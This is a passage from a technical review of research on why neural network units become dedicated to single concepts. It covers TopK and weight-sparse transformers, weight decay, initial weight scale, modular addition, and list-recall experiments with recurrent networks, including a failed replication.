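Some recent language models enforce sparsity with a TopK function, which keeps the $K$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied it to the residual stream, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions in all but the last two layers. They measured selectivity by how widely a unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary. In the early layers of an ordinary model, the typical unit's spread was equivalent to responding equally to more than 10,000 word fragments, compared with roughly 400 to 1,100 in the TopK models. This is a large improvement but still far from one word per unit. Some units had a clear theme, such as work, and amplifying the work unit steered the model towards writing about work.

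The largest model performed much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, when guessing would score about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues say accuracy differed by a few points, which fits some of their other benchmarks but not ARC-Easy.

Sparsity seems to harm performance less in the MLP layers, where designers can add units to compensate. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying their width and $K$. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many units to keep the loss constant. Their main model had 8,192 MLP units in each of its five layers, with at most eight active at a time.

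To score a unit, they had a language model describe the text that activated it most, then use that description to guess which of 20 other passages would activate it:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 0.61 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.67 |
| Sparse | 0.87 |

The comparison at equal width is good evidence that sparsity itself made the units easier to interpret, at least in a small model trained on simple stories. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense unit combined about 150 of the sparse units.

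Passing the test is still weak evidence that a unit is dedicated to one concept. Half of the passages activated the unit, whereas the average unit is active for at most one word fragment in 1,024. Most of the other passages would have been unrelated to the unit's description and therefore easy to rule out. TopK limits how many units respond to each word, but it still allows a unit to respond to several rare, unrelated concepts. Korznikov and colleagues note that units also remain polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input.

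## Weight decay, initial weights and sparse connections

Most networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Weight decay affects a unit's responses only by changing the weights, whereas penalties on activity act on the responses directly.

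### Weight decay as a penalty on units

In a layer without an activation function, weight decay does not favour dedicated units. In the earlier example of two dedicated units with the output $3h_1 + h_2$, the incoming weights are 1 and 1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 1, so the squares add up to 12. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the four incoming weights have size 0.71 and the outgoing weights are $2\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, so the squares add up to $2 + 8 + 2 = 12$ again. As with an L2 penalty on activity, the sum stays the same for any angle and any number of units.

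With a ReLU, the network can't rotate its units freely, but it can still rescale them. Suppose a unit has incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $a$, so that it contributes $a\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ to the output. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $a$ by $c$ leaves this contribution unchanged, but the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a^2}{c^2} + c^2\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

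The penalty is smallest when $|a| = \lVert w\rVert$, where it equals $|a|\,\lVert w\rVert$. For example, a unit with $a = 8$ and $\lVert w\rVert = 2$ has a penalty of 34. Changing both to 4 keeps the output the same and lowers the penalty to 16.

At the lowest loss, every unit must be balanced in this way, so the total penalty is the sum of $|a|\,\lVert w\rVert$ over the units. Rescaling each unit so that $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ reduces this to the sum of the $|a|$, an L1 penalty with one term per unit. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several outputs by replacing $|a|$ with the length of the unit's vector of outgoing weights. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) restates the result as an equivalence with the group lasso, a penalty that tends to remove whole units.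 *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) points out that in a linear model, by contrast, an L2 penalty makes weights smaller without setting them to zero.

A network with few active units need not have dedicated ones. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are never negative and the next layer needs only their sum. Two dedicated units have a penalty of 1 each, but one unit with incoming weights of 1 and 1 can compute $p+q$ with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$. If the next layer needs $p$ and $q$ separately, mixing them has a higher penalty. A ReLU unit for $p-q$ gives zero whenever $q$ is larger, so the network needs a third unit for $q-p$:

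| Needed by the next layer | Penalty with dedicated units | Penalty with mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| $p+q$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| $p$ and $q$ separately | 2 | 3 |

Even the advantage in the second row disappears if the network can use large unpenalised biases. A big enough bias keeps the unit for $p-q$ above zero, so the third unit is unnecessary and both codes have a penalty of 2. Weight decay therefore favours dedicated units if later layers need the concepts separately and the ReLU sets some negative inputs to zero. It neither favours nor discourages duplicate units, because two identical units at half strength have the same penalty as one at full strength.

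Weight decay also discourages networks from using separate units to detect the same feature for different outputs. Suppose one unit detects wheels for the output "car" and a nearly identical unit detects them for the output "bus", each with an outgoing weight of 1. Their total penalty is 2, while a single unit connected to both outputs has a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$. Shenouda and colleagues proved that merging two such units always lowers the total loss if their incoming weights are similar enough. Units are therefore less likely to serve only one output class, but the merged unit still detects only wheels.

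These results describe the lowest-loss solution, which training may not find. *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay rarely reaches the sparse solutions the theory allows, and proposes a different training algorithm to find them.

### Modular addition

The best-understood case of specialised units under a weight penalty is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. A network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $p-1$, and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime number $p$. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solves this task by turning numbers into positions on a circle. For a frequency $k$, it can score each candidate answer $c$ with

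$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. Adding up the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out more.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained why each unit settles on one frequency. They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a weight for $a$ to a weight for $b$ and squares the sum. If both sets of weights are waves of the same frequency, the square contains a wave that depends on $a+b$, and the outgoing weights can pick it out.

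A very small weight penalty favours the solution with the largest margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, for a given overall size of the weights. Averaged over the data, a unit's contribution to this gap is proportional to

$$\sum_j \hat{u}_j\,\hat{v}_j\,\hat{w}_j$$

where the three factors are the strengths of frequency $j$ in the unit's weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the output (assuming that the waves line up). Suppose a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies while the sum of squares stays the same. Every strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and every product by a factor of 2.83, so the two products together come to only 71% of the original. Concentrating on one frequency gives a larger margin for the same weights.

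Morwani and colleagues proved that if the layer has at least $4(p-1)$ units, every unit in a maximum-margin network uses exactly one frequency, and each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies has at least one unit. Their experiments used $p = 71$, for which the result applies to layers with at least 280 units and there are 35 frequencies. Networks without these single-frequency units can also produce the correct output for every input, but their margins are smaller.

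The proof uses a slightly unusual penalty, the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. Networks trained with this penalty had almost exactly one frequency per unit. The result carries over fairly well to standard training. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90% of the power in a unit's incoming weights.

Whether these units count as dedicated depends on the choice of concepts. A unit with frequency 5 goes through five waves as $a$ runs from 0 to 70, so it responds to many numbers and many answers. It would score poorly on any measure of class selectivity, and researchers discovered its specialisation only by analysing frequencies. Each frequency also has several units, whose waves are shifted relative to one another.

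Morwani and colleagues found a different code for a task in which the network has to multiply $k$ relevant inputs, each 1 or −1, and ignore the others. Every active unit in a maximum-margin network gives all $k$ relevant inputs weights of equal magnitude, so no unit represents just one of them. They also cite a proof by Ido Bronstein and colleagues about networks that detect whether all the inputs in at least one of several separate groups are on. Maximum-margin ReLU networks for this task have units that align with single groups. The same preference for large margins therefore leads to units for frequencies, products or groups, depending on the task.

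### Weight decay and feature superposition

Weight decay also affects how many features a network represents. In the earlier toy model with two features and one hidden unit, the squared weights add to 1 if the network drops a feature and to 2 if the features share the unit. When each feature is present 10% of the time and the importances are 1 and 0.1, sharing lowers the loss by 0.0015. If we add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squares and keep the weights at these values, sharing is worse than dropping a feature once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.0015.

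Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this effect to control the degree of superposition. They trained a similar toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. At each step they changed the direction $w_i$ of every feature by

$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\gamma\,w_i & \text{if } \gamma \ge 0 \\[4pt] -\eta\gamma\,w_i\left(\dfrac{1}{\lVert w_i\rVert} - 1\right) & \text{if } \gamma < 0\end{cases}$$

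in addition to the usual update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive $\gamma$ is ordinary weight decay, and a negative one pushes every direction towards a length of 1.

Large weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, usually the most common ones, and ignored the rest. With small or negative decay, the network represented almost all the features as overlapping directions. Both results held across a range of assumptions about how common the features were.

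Reducing superposition in this way does not create dedicated units, because the toy model's hidden layer has no privileged basis. The representation also becomes clearer because the network leaves some features out. Toy networks with strong superposition had lower losses than equally wide networks with weak superposition.

Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, and suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could make these models more efficient. They did not train language models with different amounts of decay to test this. They did find strong superposition in the output weights of all four families of language models they examined, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Weight decay is standard in language-model training, so at its usual strength it evidently does not prevent superposition.

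### The scale of the initial weights

When a network's weights barely change during training, its units keep most of their initial responses. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) distinguishes a lazy regime, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values, from a rich regime, in which the network learns new features. Large initial weights tend to produce the lazy regime and small ones the rich regime, although the relative size of the weights in different layers also matters.

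For a ReLU unit, the equations of gradient descent show why. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, separates the unit's strength, $q = a\lVert w\rVert$, from its direction, $s = w/\lVert w\rVert$, which determines what it responds to. With very small steps, they change at the rates

$$\dot{q} = -(a^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2)\,B, \qquad \dot{s} = -\frac{a}{\lVert w\rVert}\,T$$

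where $B$ and $T$ depend on the network's remaining error. If $a$ and $\lVert w\rVert$ are both 10, the factor for strength is 200 and the factor for direction is 1. The network can then remove its error by adjusting strengths before the units have turned much. If both are 0.1, the factors are 0.02 and 1, so the units have time to turn towards useful features while their contributions are still small. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, proved that units starting from small weights specialise in this way on one type of clustered data.

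The ratio $a/\lVert w\rVert$ can also determine whether one unit learns a feature or several share it. Wang started eight units with the same direction and the same strength of 1/8, and trained them to reproduce a single target unit. When all eight had the same ratio, they stayed identical and each learned an eighth of the feature. Wang then gave one unit a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and gave the other seven the reverse. That one unit learned the whole feature, and the contributions of the other seven fell to zero. The two networks still computed the same function as each other at the start of training and at the end.

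In that experiment, the initial ratio was about 256 for the favoured unit and 1/256 for the others, so the favoured unit could turn about 65,000 times as fast in response to the same error. Once it matched the target, almost no error was left to turn the other units. Wang proved this for a single target feature and normally distributed inputs. In experiments with two target features, changing which two of eight units had the advantage changed which units learned the features. But when both favoured units started closer to the same feature, other units sometimes kept part of the second feature.

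Ratios this extreme are unlikely in ordinary training, where units in a layer usually start with similar weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $a^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ stays constant for each unit unless weight decay is used, which makes it shrink exponentially. An initial advantage then matters only if the unit specialises quickly enough.

Small initial weights do not always lead to dedicated units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studied ReLU networks that learn features while performing a task in several contexts, with some outputs common to all contexts and others specific to one. The networks tended to reuse units across contexts, more so as the number of contexts rose from three to five. Training moves units towards useful features, and those features may well be useful in many contexts.

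Large initial weights may also help. In Martin's recurrent networks, larger initial weights went with more selective units. The theory of lazy training is compatible with this, because it predicts that units keep their initial responses, some of which may be selective by chance. Suppose each random unit responds to each of ten items with probability 0.1. The chance that it responds to exactly one is $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or 39%. With 1,000 items, the chance is practically zero. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated the weights of their trained units, effectively none remained specialised, so chance could not explain the specialisation in a task with 25 clusters.

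The effect of larger weights also depends on the activation function. Suppose a sigmoid unit's sum is 1 for one item and −1 for another, which gives activations of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying its incoming weights by five changes the activations to 0.993 and 0.007, which widens the gap between them from 0.46 to 0.99. It also makes the unit's slope at these sums about 30 times smaller, so training changes the unit more slowly. In a ReLU unit without a bias, larger incoming weights would only multiply all the activations by the same factor.

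The two sets of findings are therefore compatible if large weights preserve or sharpen selectivity that units already have by chance, while small weights let units become selective during training. To check this, researchers could measure the same units before and after training, and vary the incoming weights, the outgoing weights and the number of items separately. If this explanation is right about large weights, most units that are selective after training should have been selective before it, and their share should fall as the number of items grows.

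### Weight-sparse transformers

A more forceful approach is to remove most connections. Unlike the L2 penalty, the number of nonzero weights depends heavily on the choice of axes. Copying 1,000 concepts to 1,000 dedicated units takes 1,000 connections, but after a typical rotation of the units it takes a million.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformer language models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They began with dense models and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a concept over many dimensions.

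To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

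The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. The first MLP layer produces one signal that is positive for both kinds of opening mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These signals resemble the mixed code $p+q$ and $p-q$, but they are easy to interpret because "quotation mark" and "type of quotation mark" are natural concepts for this task.

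In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone.

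Only some of the units in the quotation-mark circuit responded to a single concept throughout the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in dense models. Some units conveyed information, such as the depth of a list, through how strongly they responded as well as whether they were active.

The models also allowed at most one in four activations to be nonzero. This limit could account for some of the improvement, since Korznikov and colleagues made units much easier to interpret by limiting MLP activity alone, although their limit was far stricter. Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights allowed more units to be active before features became polysemantic, which suggests that sparse connections have a separate effect.

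Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes both this size limit and the large amount of computation needed for training as continuing problems.

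*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) broadly replicated the main result on children's stories, finding clearly smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker effect on the third. It also raised doubts about the circuits, because the search can assemble one for something the model never learned to do. Drori searched for circuits that performed a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

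Some units also changed their roles when the search removed the rest of the model. One unit responded to male names in the full model, but in the circuit it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. In another task, many circuits failed almost completely on a type of sentence that the full model usually got right. Drori set the removed units to zero, which may be less faithful than fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The results cast doubt on the method for finding circuits, but Drori notes that they provide little evidence about the value of sparse training itself.

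In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short rule describing where the removal changed the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule had to cover no more than half of the text and account for at least 75% of the weight's effect.

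| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. But single weights matter much less in dense models, so part of the difference may arise because their effects are too small to describe reliably. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable short rule.

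Sparse connections make circuits smaller and units easier to interpret, but dense models can also have small circuits made of individual units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP units were enough to control an ordinary model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

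## Recurrence and holding several items at once

A network that must remember a list has to hold several items in the same units at once. Bowers's group, which devised the strict gap measure of selectivity, argues that this leads networks to dedicate units to individual items. Martin repeated one of the group's experiments with somewhat different training methods and found no such units.

### The superposition catastrophe

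If four items have the codes 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101, the first two add up to 1111, and so do the last two, so a layer in the state 1111 could be holding either pair. The chimpanzee with a leek and the gorilla with an onion were an example of this ambiguity.

The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg named the problem the superposition catastrophe in the 1980s. His *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* illustrates it with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who designed some of the first neural networks. One neuron responds to a triangle, one to a square, one to anything in the upper half of the picture and one to anything in the lower half. All four are active whether the triangle is above the square or the square is above the triangle.

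Each of Rosenblatt's neurons is dedicated to one property, but their activity is still ambiguous when two objects appear together, because nothing records which shape goes with which place. Neurons for whole combinations, such as "triangle above", would solve this, but von der Malsburg objects that the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. He proposes instead that neurons representing the same object fire together, and that different objects take turns. Taking turns is slow, and ordinary artificial units can't use this method because they produce a single number at each step.

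Distributed codes need not be ambiguous when added together, however. The codes A = 1110, B = 1101, C = 1011 and D = 0111 are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each pair has a different total:

| Pair | Total | Total if units can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2211 | 1111 |
| A and C | 2121 | 1111 |
| A and D | 1221 | 1111 |
| B and C | 2112 | 1111 |
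| B and D | 1212 | 1111 |
| C and D | 1122 | 1111 |

Each item adds 3 to the layer's total activity, so a total of 6 means two items are present. Item A is the only one that doesn't activate unit 4, so subtracting unit 4's activation from the number of items gives 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent. The other three items can be decoded the same way from the other three units. This method fails if the units saturate, as sigmoid units do, because all six pairs then produce the same activations, as the last column shows.

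Each of these units is silent for exactly one item, so a localist could call it a dedicated unit in reverse. The patterns 1100, 1010, 1001 and 0111 are also linearly independent, but three of their four units respond to two items each, so that description does not fit those three.

A layer of 200 units can't have linearly independent codes for 300 words, but it doesn't need them if lists are short, because it only has to tell apart small sets of words. Suppose the units can take any value, each word has a random pattern of 1s and −1s across them, and the layer adds up the patterns of the words on the list. To check for a word, we multiply the total by that word's pattern, unit by unit, and add up the results. A word on the list contributes 200 to its own score, and each other listed word adds or subtracts about 14. If we accept every word that scores above 100, a list of three produces a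 false word about once in 150 lists, while a list of seven produces about one per list. Feature superposition relies on the same principle. Training could find better patterns than random ones, but saturation would make the task harder.

### Networks trained to recall lists

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-term memory for serial order*, built a recurrent network that received a list of letters one at a time and then repeated them in order. It reproduced many features of human short-term memory. The network held the whole list as a blend in one hidden layer of 200 units. They argued that its codes were distributed and that it resolved ambiguous blends by choosing the most likely list, given what it had seen in training.

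In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues adapted this network to a simpler task. The network received a list of three-letter words and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once, without reproducing their order. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, many hidden units became selective for a single word. There were more of them when the lists were longer and when the input codes for different letters overlapped more. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit with a gap above 0.5. A vocabulary of 300 words is too large for 200 units to have one unit per word, and there the units became selective for letters instead:

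| Words per list | Final accuracy | Letter-selective units (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The increase from 0 to 28 matches the argument's prediction. But the seven-word networks mostly failed at their task, so their letter units can't have been enough to solve it.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, then asked whether such units also help a network to recall words it has never seen. This time the network had to repeat the words in order, one at a time, by activating three of 30 output units for each word. Training on lists used between one and nine words and continued until the network recalled half of all six-word lists. Other networks learned the same words one at a time. A letter counted as having a dedicated unit if the gap exceeded 0.1:

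| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letters with a dedicated unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 of 30 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| Lists | 30 | almost none | 0 of 30 |
| Lists | 300 | close to that for familiar words | 23 of 30 |

Fourteen letters had a dedicated unit at the stricter threshold of 0.5. One of these units had an activation close to 1 for every word containing "k", familiar or new, and close to 0 for all other words. Five repeat runs gave similar numbers, and again only the last condition produced dedicated units. Selectivity changed far more than activity sparsity. A typical word activated 20% of the hidden units after training on lists from the small vocabulary and 14% after training on lists from the large one.

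Bowers and colleagues attribute the pattern to how many combinations of familiar words could have produced a given blend. With 30 words, there are few, so the network can use a distributed code and pick the most likely combination. This makes it turn new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit for this to work, so the network learns letter units, which don't require it to favour familiar words. The small number of examples can't be the only cause of the failure on new words in the third row, since the network that learned the same 30 words one at a time recalled most new words.

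This explanation is incomplete, however, because letter units don't remove the ambiguity Rosenblatt described. "Ban" and "cop" contain the same letters as "bop" and "can", so units for single letters would respond identically to both pairs. If two words share no letters, their letters can form two words in three other ways. The probability that both words are in the large vocabulary is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, for each of these alternatives, so roughly a quarter of such pairs would be confused with another familiar pair. All such pairs would be ambiguous for a network that can also recall new words. Letter units could reduce confusion between letters, but the network must also represent which letters belong together and which word came first.

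The group's two studies also disagree about the small vocabulary, which is a problem for the theory. Lists of 30 words produced many word-selective units in 2014 and no selective units in 2015. The tasks differed, since the earlier network had one output unit per word and the later one had one per letter. Still, the later network recalled its familiar lists without dedicated units, as Martin points out, so a network does not always need them to hold several items at once.

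### Older models and harder tasks

Bowers and colleagues tested their account on earlier networks that differed in size and training. They predicted that those able to recall new items would contain letter-selective units and the others would not. Botvinick and Plaut had trained a network with 75 hidden units on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables, and it had recalled the missing one. When Bowers and colleagues retrained this network, 18 of its units had gaps above 0.5. A network trained on 500 of 600 syllables had 12 such units, and a network that had failed to recall a new letter had none.

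Botvinick and Plaut's original 2006 model, which could not handle new letters, had no unit above 0.5 either. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, nevertheless later summarized the group's work as showing that this model learned localist codes. The group's own measurements better fit the original claim that the model learned a distributed code.

These successful predictions support a link between letter units and the recall of new items. They don't show that the units cause this recall, because the networks that generalised had also seen far more letter combinations in training.

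Learning lists from the large vocabulary took 15 million trials, compared with three million for the small one, so the units might have been a result of long or difficult training. To test this, Bowers and colleagues trained networks on single words from the large vocabulary and made the task harder by removing hidden units:

| Hidden units | Training trials | New words recalled | Units with a gap above 0.5 |
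|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 96.7% | 0 |
| 25 | 700,000 | 88.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 83.9% | 0 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The network trained for ten million trials had only ten units for 30 letters, so it could not give each letter its own unit. The networks with enough units were trained for at most 200,000 trials. A better control would keep 200 units and train on single words for 15 million trials. The group trained its single-word networks of that size for only one million.

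### Removing the letter units

The network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had 33 letter-selective units with gaps above 0.1 in either direction. Bowers and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Removing one of the 29 units that switched on for their letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words containing that letter, a large effect for one unit out of 200, but had almost no effect on other words.

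The effect of removing a unit varied widely, and the unit's gap predicted it poorly. One of the two units for "i" had a gap of 0.99, and removing it did no harm. The other had a gap of only 0.42, but without it the network failed on every word containing "i". Removing the only selective unit for "x", which had a gap of 0.86, also had no effect, so duplicates can't explain every case in which removal did no harm. Removing a unit caused failures on an average of 16% of the words containing its letter for the 14 units with gaps of at least 0.5, and 33% for the 15 units with smaller gaps.

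The other four units switched off for their letter. Removing the unit for "o" made the network fail on every word without an "o", and removing one of the units for "v" made it fail on 97% of words without a "v". Bowers and colleagues conclude that these units stand for every letter except one and should not count as localist. The result fits equally well with each unit representing a single letter by switching off. If an inactive unit represents "o", then removing that unit has the same effect on the rest of the network as putting an "o" in every word, which would cause errors only on words without an "o".

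Martin argues that partial failures are typical of distributed codes, in which other units carry some of the same information. On this view, the selective units are the most readable members of larger patterns. The lesion results support this for "x" and for the first "i" unit, but the second "i" unit is close to being a dedicated unit that the network depends on. However, the group ran these tests with single words. A unit that the network can do without for one word might be essential when the layer holds six words, which is the condition that supposedly produced the unit.

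### A failed replication

Martin set out to repeat the 2014 study, using the version that codes each letter with three input units. The networks again had 200 hidden units and learned lists of one, three, five or seven words from vocabularies of 30 or 300. Martin trained five networks for each condition and measured selectivity at every position in the list, whereas Bowers's group had used single words.

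Martin could not reproduce the original setup exactly. The original simulations ran in an older program called LENS, which used its own variant of gradient descent that carries over part of each step into the next and caps the step size. They also started each list with every hidden unit at 0.5. When Martin used these settings in modern software, the networks did not learn the task, so the new experiments used versions of the Adam optimizer and started the hidden units at zero. The first experiment used small initial weights, the second used initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original, and the third used LSTM (long short-term memory) units, a more powerful kind of recurrent unit.

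| Networks | Accuracy on seven-word lists, 300 words | Highest gap for a word, any condition | Highest gap for a letter, any condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, small initial weights | 29% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Simple recurrent, large initial weights | 36% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

No unit in any trained network reached the threshold of 0.5. List length had no significant effect on the number of selective units, even with much lower thresholds. Five networks per condition is a small sample, but an increase from 0 to 28 would have been obvious. For letters, the effect of vocabulary size was the reverse of the original effect. A simple recurrent network had about 27 units whose gap for some letter was above zero when trained with 30 words, but almost none with 300.

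Martin then measured networks that had not been trained at all. These are the average numbers of selective units at each list position, across both vocabularies and all list lengths, with a minimum gap of 0.1 for words and any positive gap for letters:

| Initial weights | Words, untrained | Words, trained | Letters, untrained | Letters, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.1 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
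| Large (−1 to 1) | 20.5 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 13.4 |

Most of the selectivity in these networks could have been there before training. One unit in an untrained network had a gap of 0.498 for a word. We would expect this if large initial weights make some units selective by chance. But the trained and untrained networks started from different random weights, so the comparison does not establish that the same units stayed selective.

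Chance also explains the effect of vocabulary size. In the small vocabulary, each letter occurs in only three words. If a unit's activations ordered the 30 words at random, the three words with a given letter would come first or last with a probability of about 0.0005. Martin used this figure to predict one such unit in ten networks, but a unit can be selective for any of 30 letters, which raises the estimate to about three per network. The actual number is higher because words that share a letter also share input weights, so a random unit tends to respond to them similarly. In the large vocabulary, each letter occurs in 30 words, and the probability that a random ordering would put all 30 first is negligible.

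The same calculation supports Bowers's group. The group found letter units with the large vocabulary, where chance can't produce them, and only when the networks had to remember several words, so the units must have developed during training.

### Optimisers and initial weights

The size of the initial weights could matter. In Martin's networks, nine input units are active for each word. With initial weights between −1 and 1, a hidden unit's summed input at the first word typically falls between about −1.7 and 1.7, giving sigmoid activations of about 0.15 to 0.85. With the small weights of the first experiment, the range is only about 0.38 to 0.62. Networks with large initial weights therefore start training with much larger differences between words, which fits the larger gaps in Martin's second experiment.

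The starting state may be more important. If 200 hidden units all start at 0.5 and the recurrent weights also lie between −1 and 1, each unit begins the list with a random extra input of about ±4. That pushes many sigmoid units almost fully off or on, where only an unusual input can change them much. Units held near zero might then specialise in a few letters. Martin's networks started at zero, so their units had no such extra input at the first word. This explanation is a guess. Martin trained networks with the original optimiser from both starting states, but none learned the task, so the comparison could not show whether the starting state affects selectivity.

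The effect of changing the optimiser is harder to interpret. Adam causes some dimensions in transformers to take extreme values, yet here the networks trained with it had fewer selective units than those trained with the LENS method. Both results can hold, because a dimension with extreme values need not be selective, but they are a reason not to expect Adam to produce dedicated units in general.

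Martin's results refute the general claim that a network needs dedicated units to hold several items. The LSTMs recalled seven words almost perfectly with hardly any selective units, and the simple networks matched the original accuracy without them. Bowers's group can still claim that holding several items at once led to letter units under its own training conditions, since the single-word networks had the same architecture and training method. Martin's results also don't test the claim about new words, because those networks had one output unit per word and could not produce a word outside the vocabulary. The later task, which used letters as outputs, has not had a comparable replication.

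### Keeping one thing for a long time

Recurrence and holding several items at once are separate pressures, although a list involves both. A feedforward network also has to represent several items at once when a picture contains several objects. In the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, this favours separate directions rather than separate units. In the experiment of Jermyn and colleagues, networks had fewer monosemantic units when more features were present at once.

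Recurrence adds a need to keep information while other input arrives. LSTMs do this with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step. Each unit has a memory $c$, which changes as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Each unit has its own forget gate $f_t$, which sets how much of its old memory it keeps, and its own input gate $i_t$, which sets how much of the new content $g_t$ it adds.

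Suppose a network must keep $p$ and discard $q$. With dedicated units, the memory is $(p, q)$, and forget gates of 1 and 0 leave $(p, 0)$. With the mixed code $(p+q,\ p-q)$, the gates produce

$$\big(f_1(p+q),\ f_2(p-q)\big)$$

Equal gates shrink $p$ and $q$ together. If only one gate is open, only $p+q$ or $p-q$ remains, and $p$ can't be recovered from either alone. The network could still remove $q$ by writing its exact opposite into the memory, but that takes a separate calculation. Gates therefore favour dedicated units when concepts have to be kept for different lengths of time.

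If two concepts always have the same lifetime, their units can have equal gates, and a mixed code works as well as a dedicated one. This may explain why Martin's LSTMs, which had to keep every word until the end of the list, had so few selective units. Their small initial weights may be another reason.

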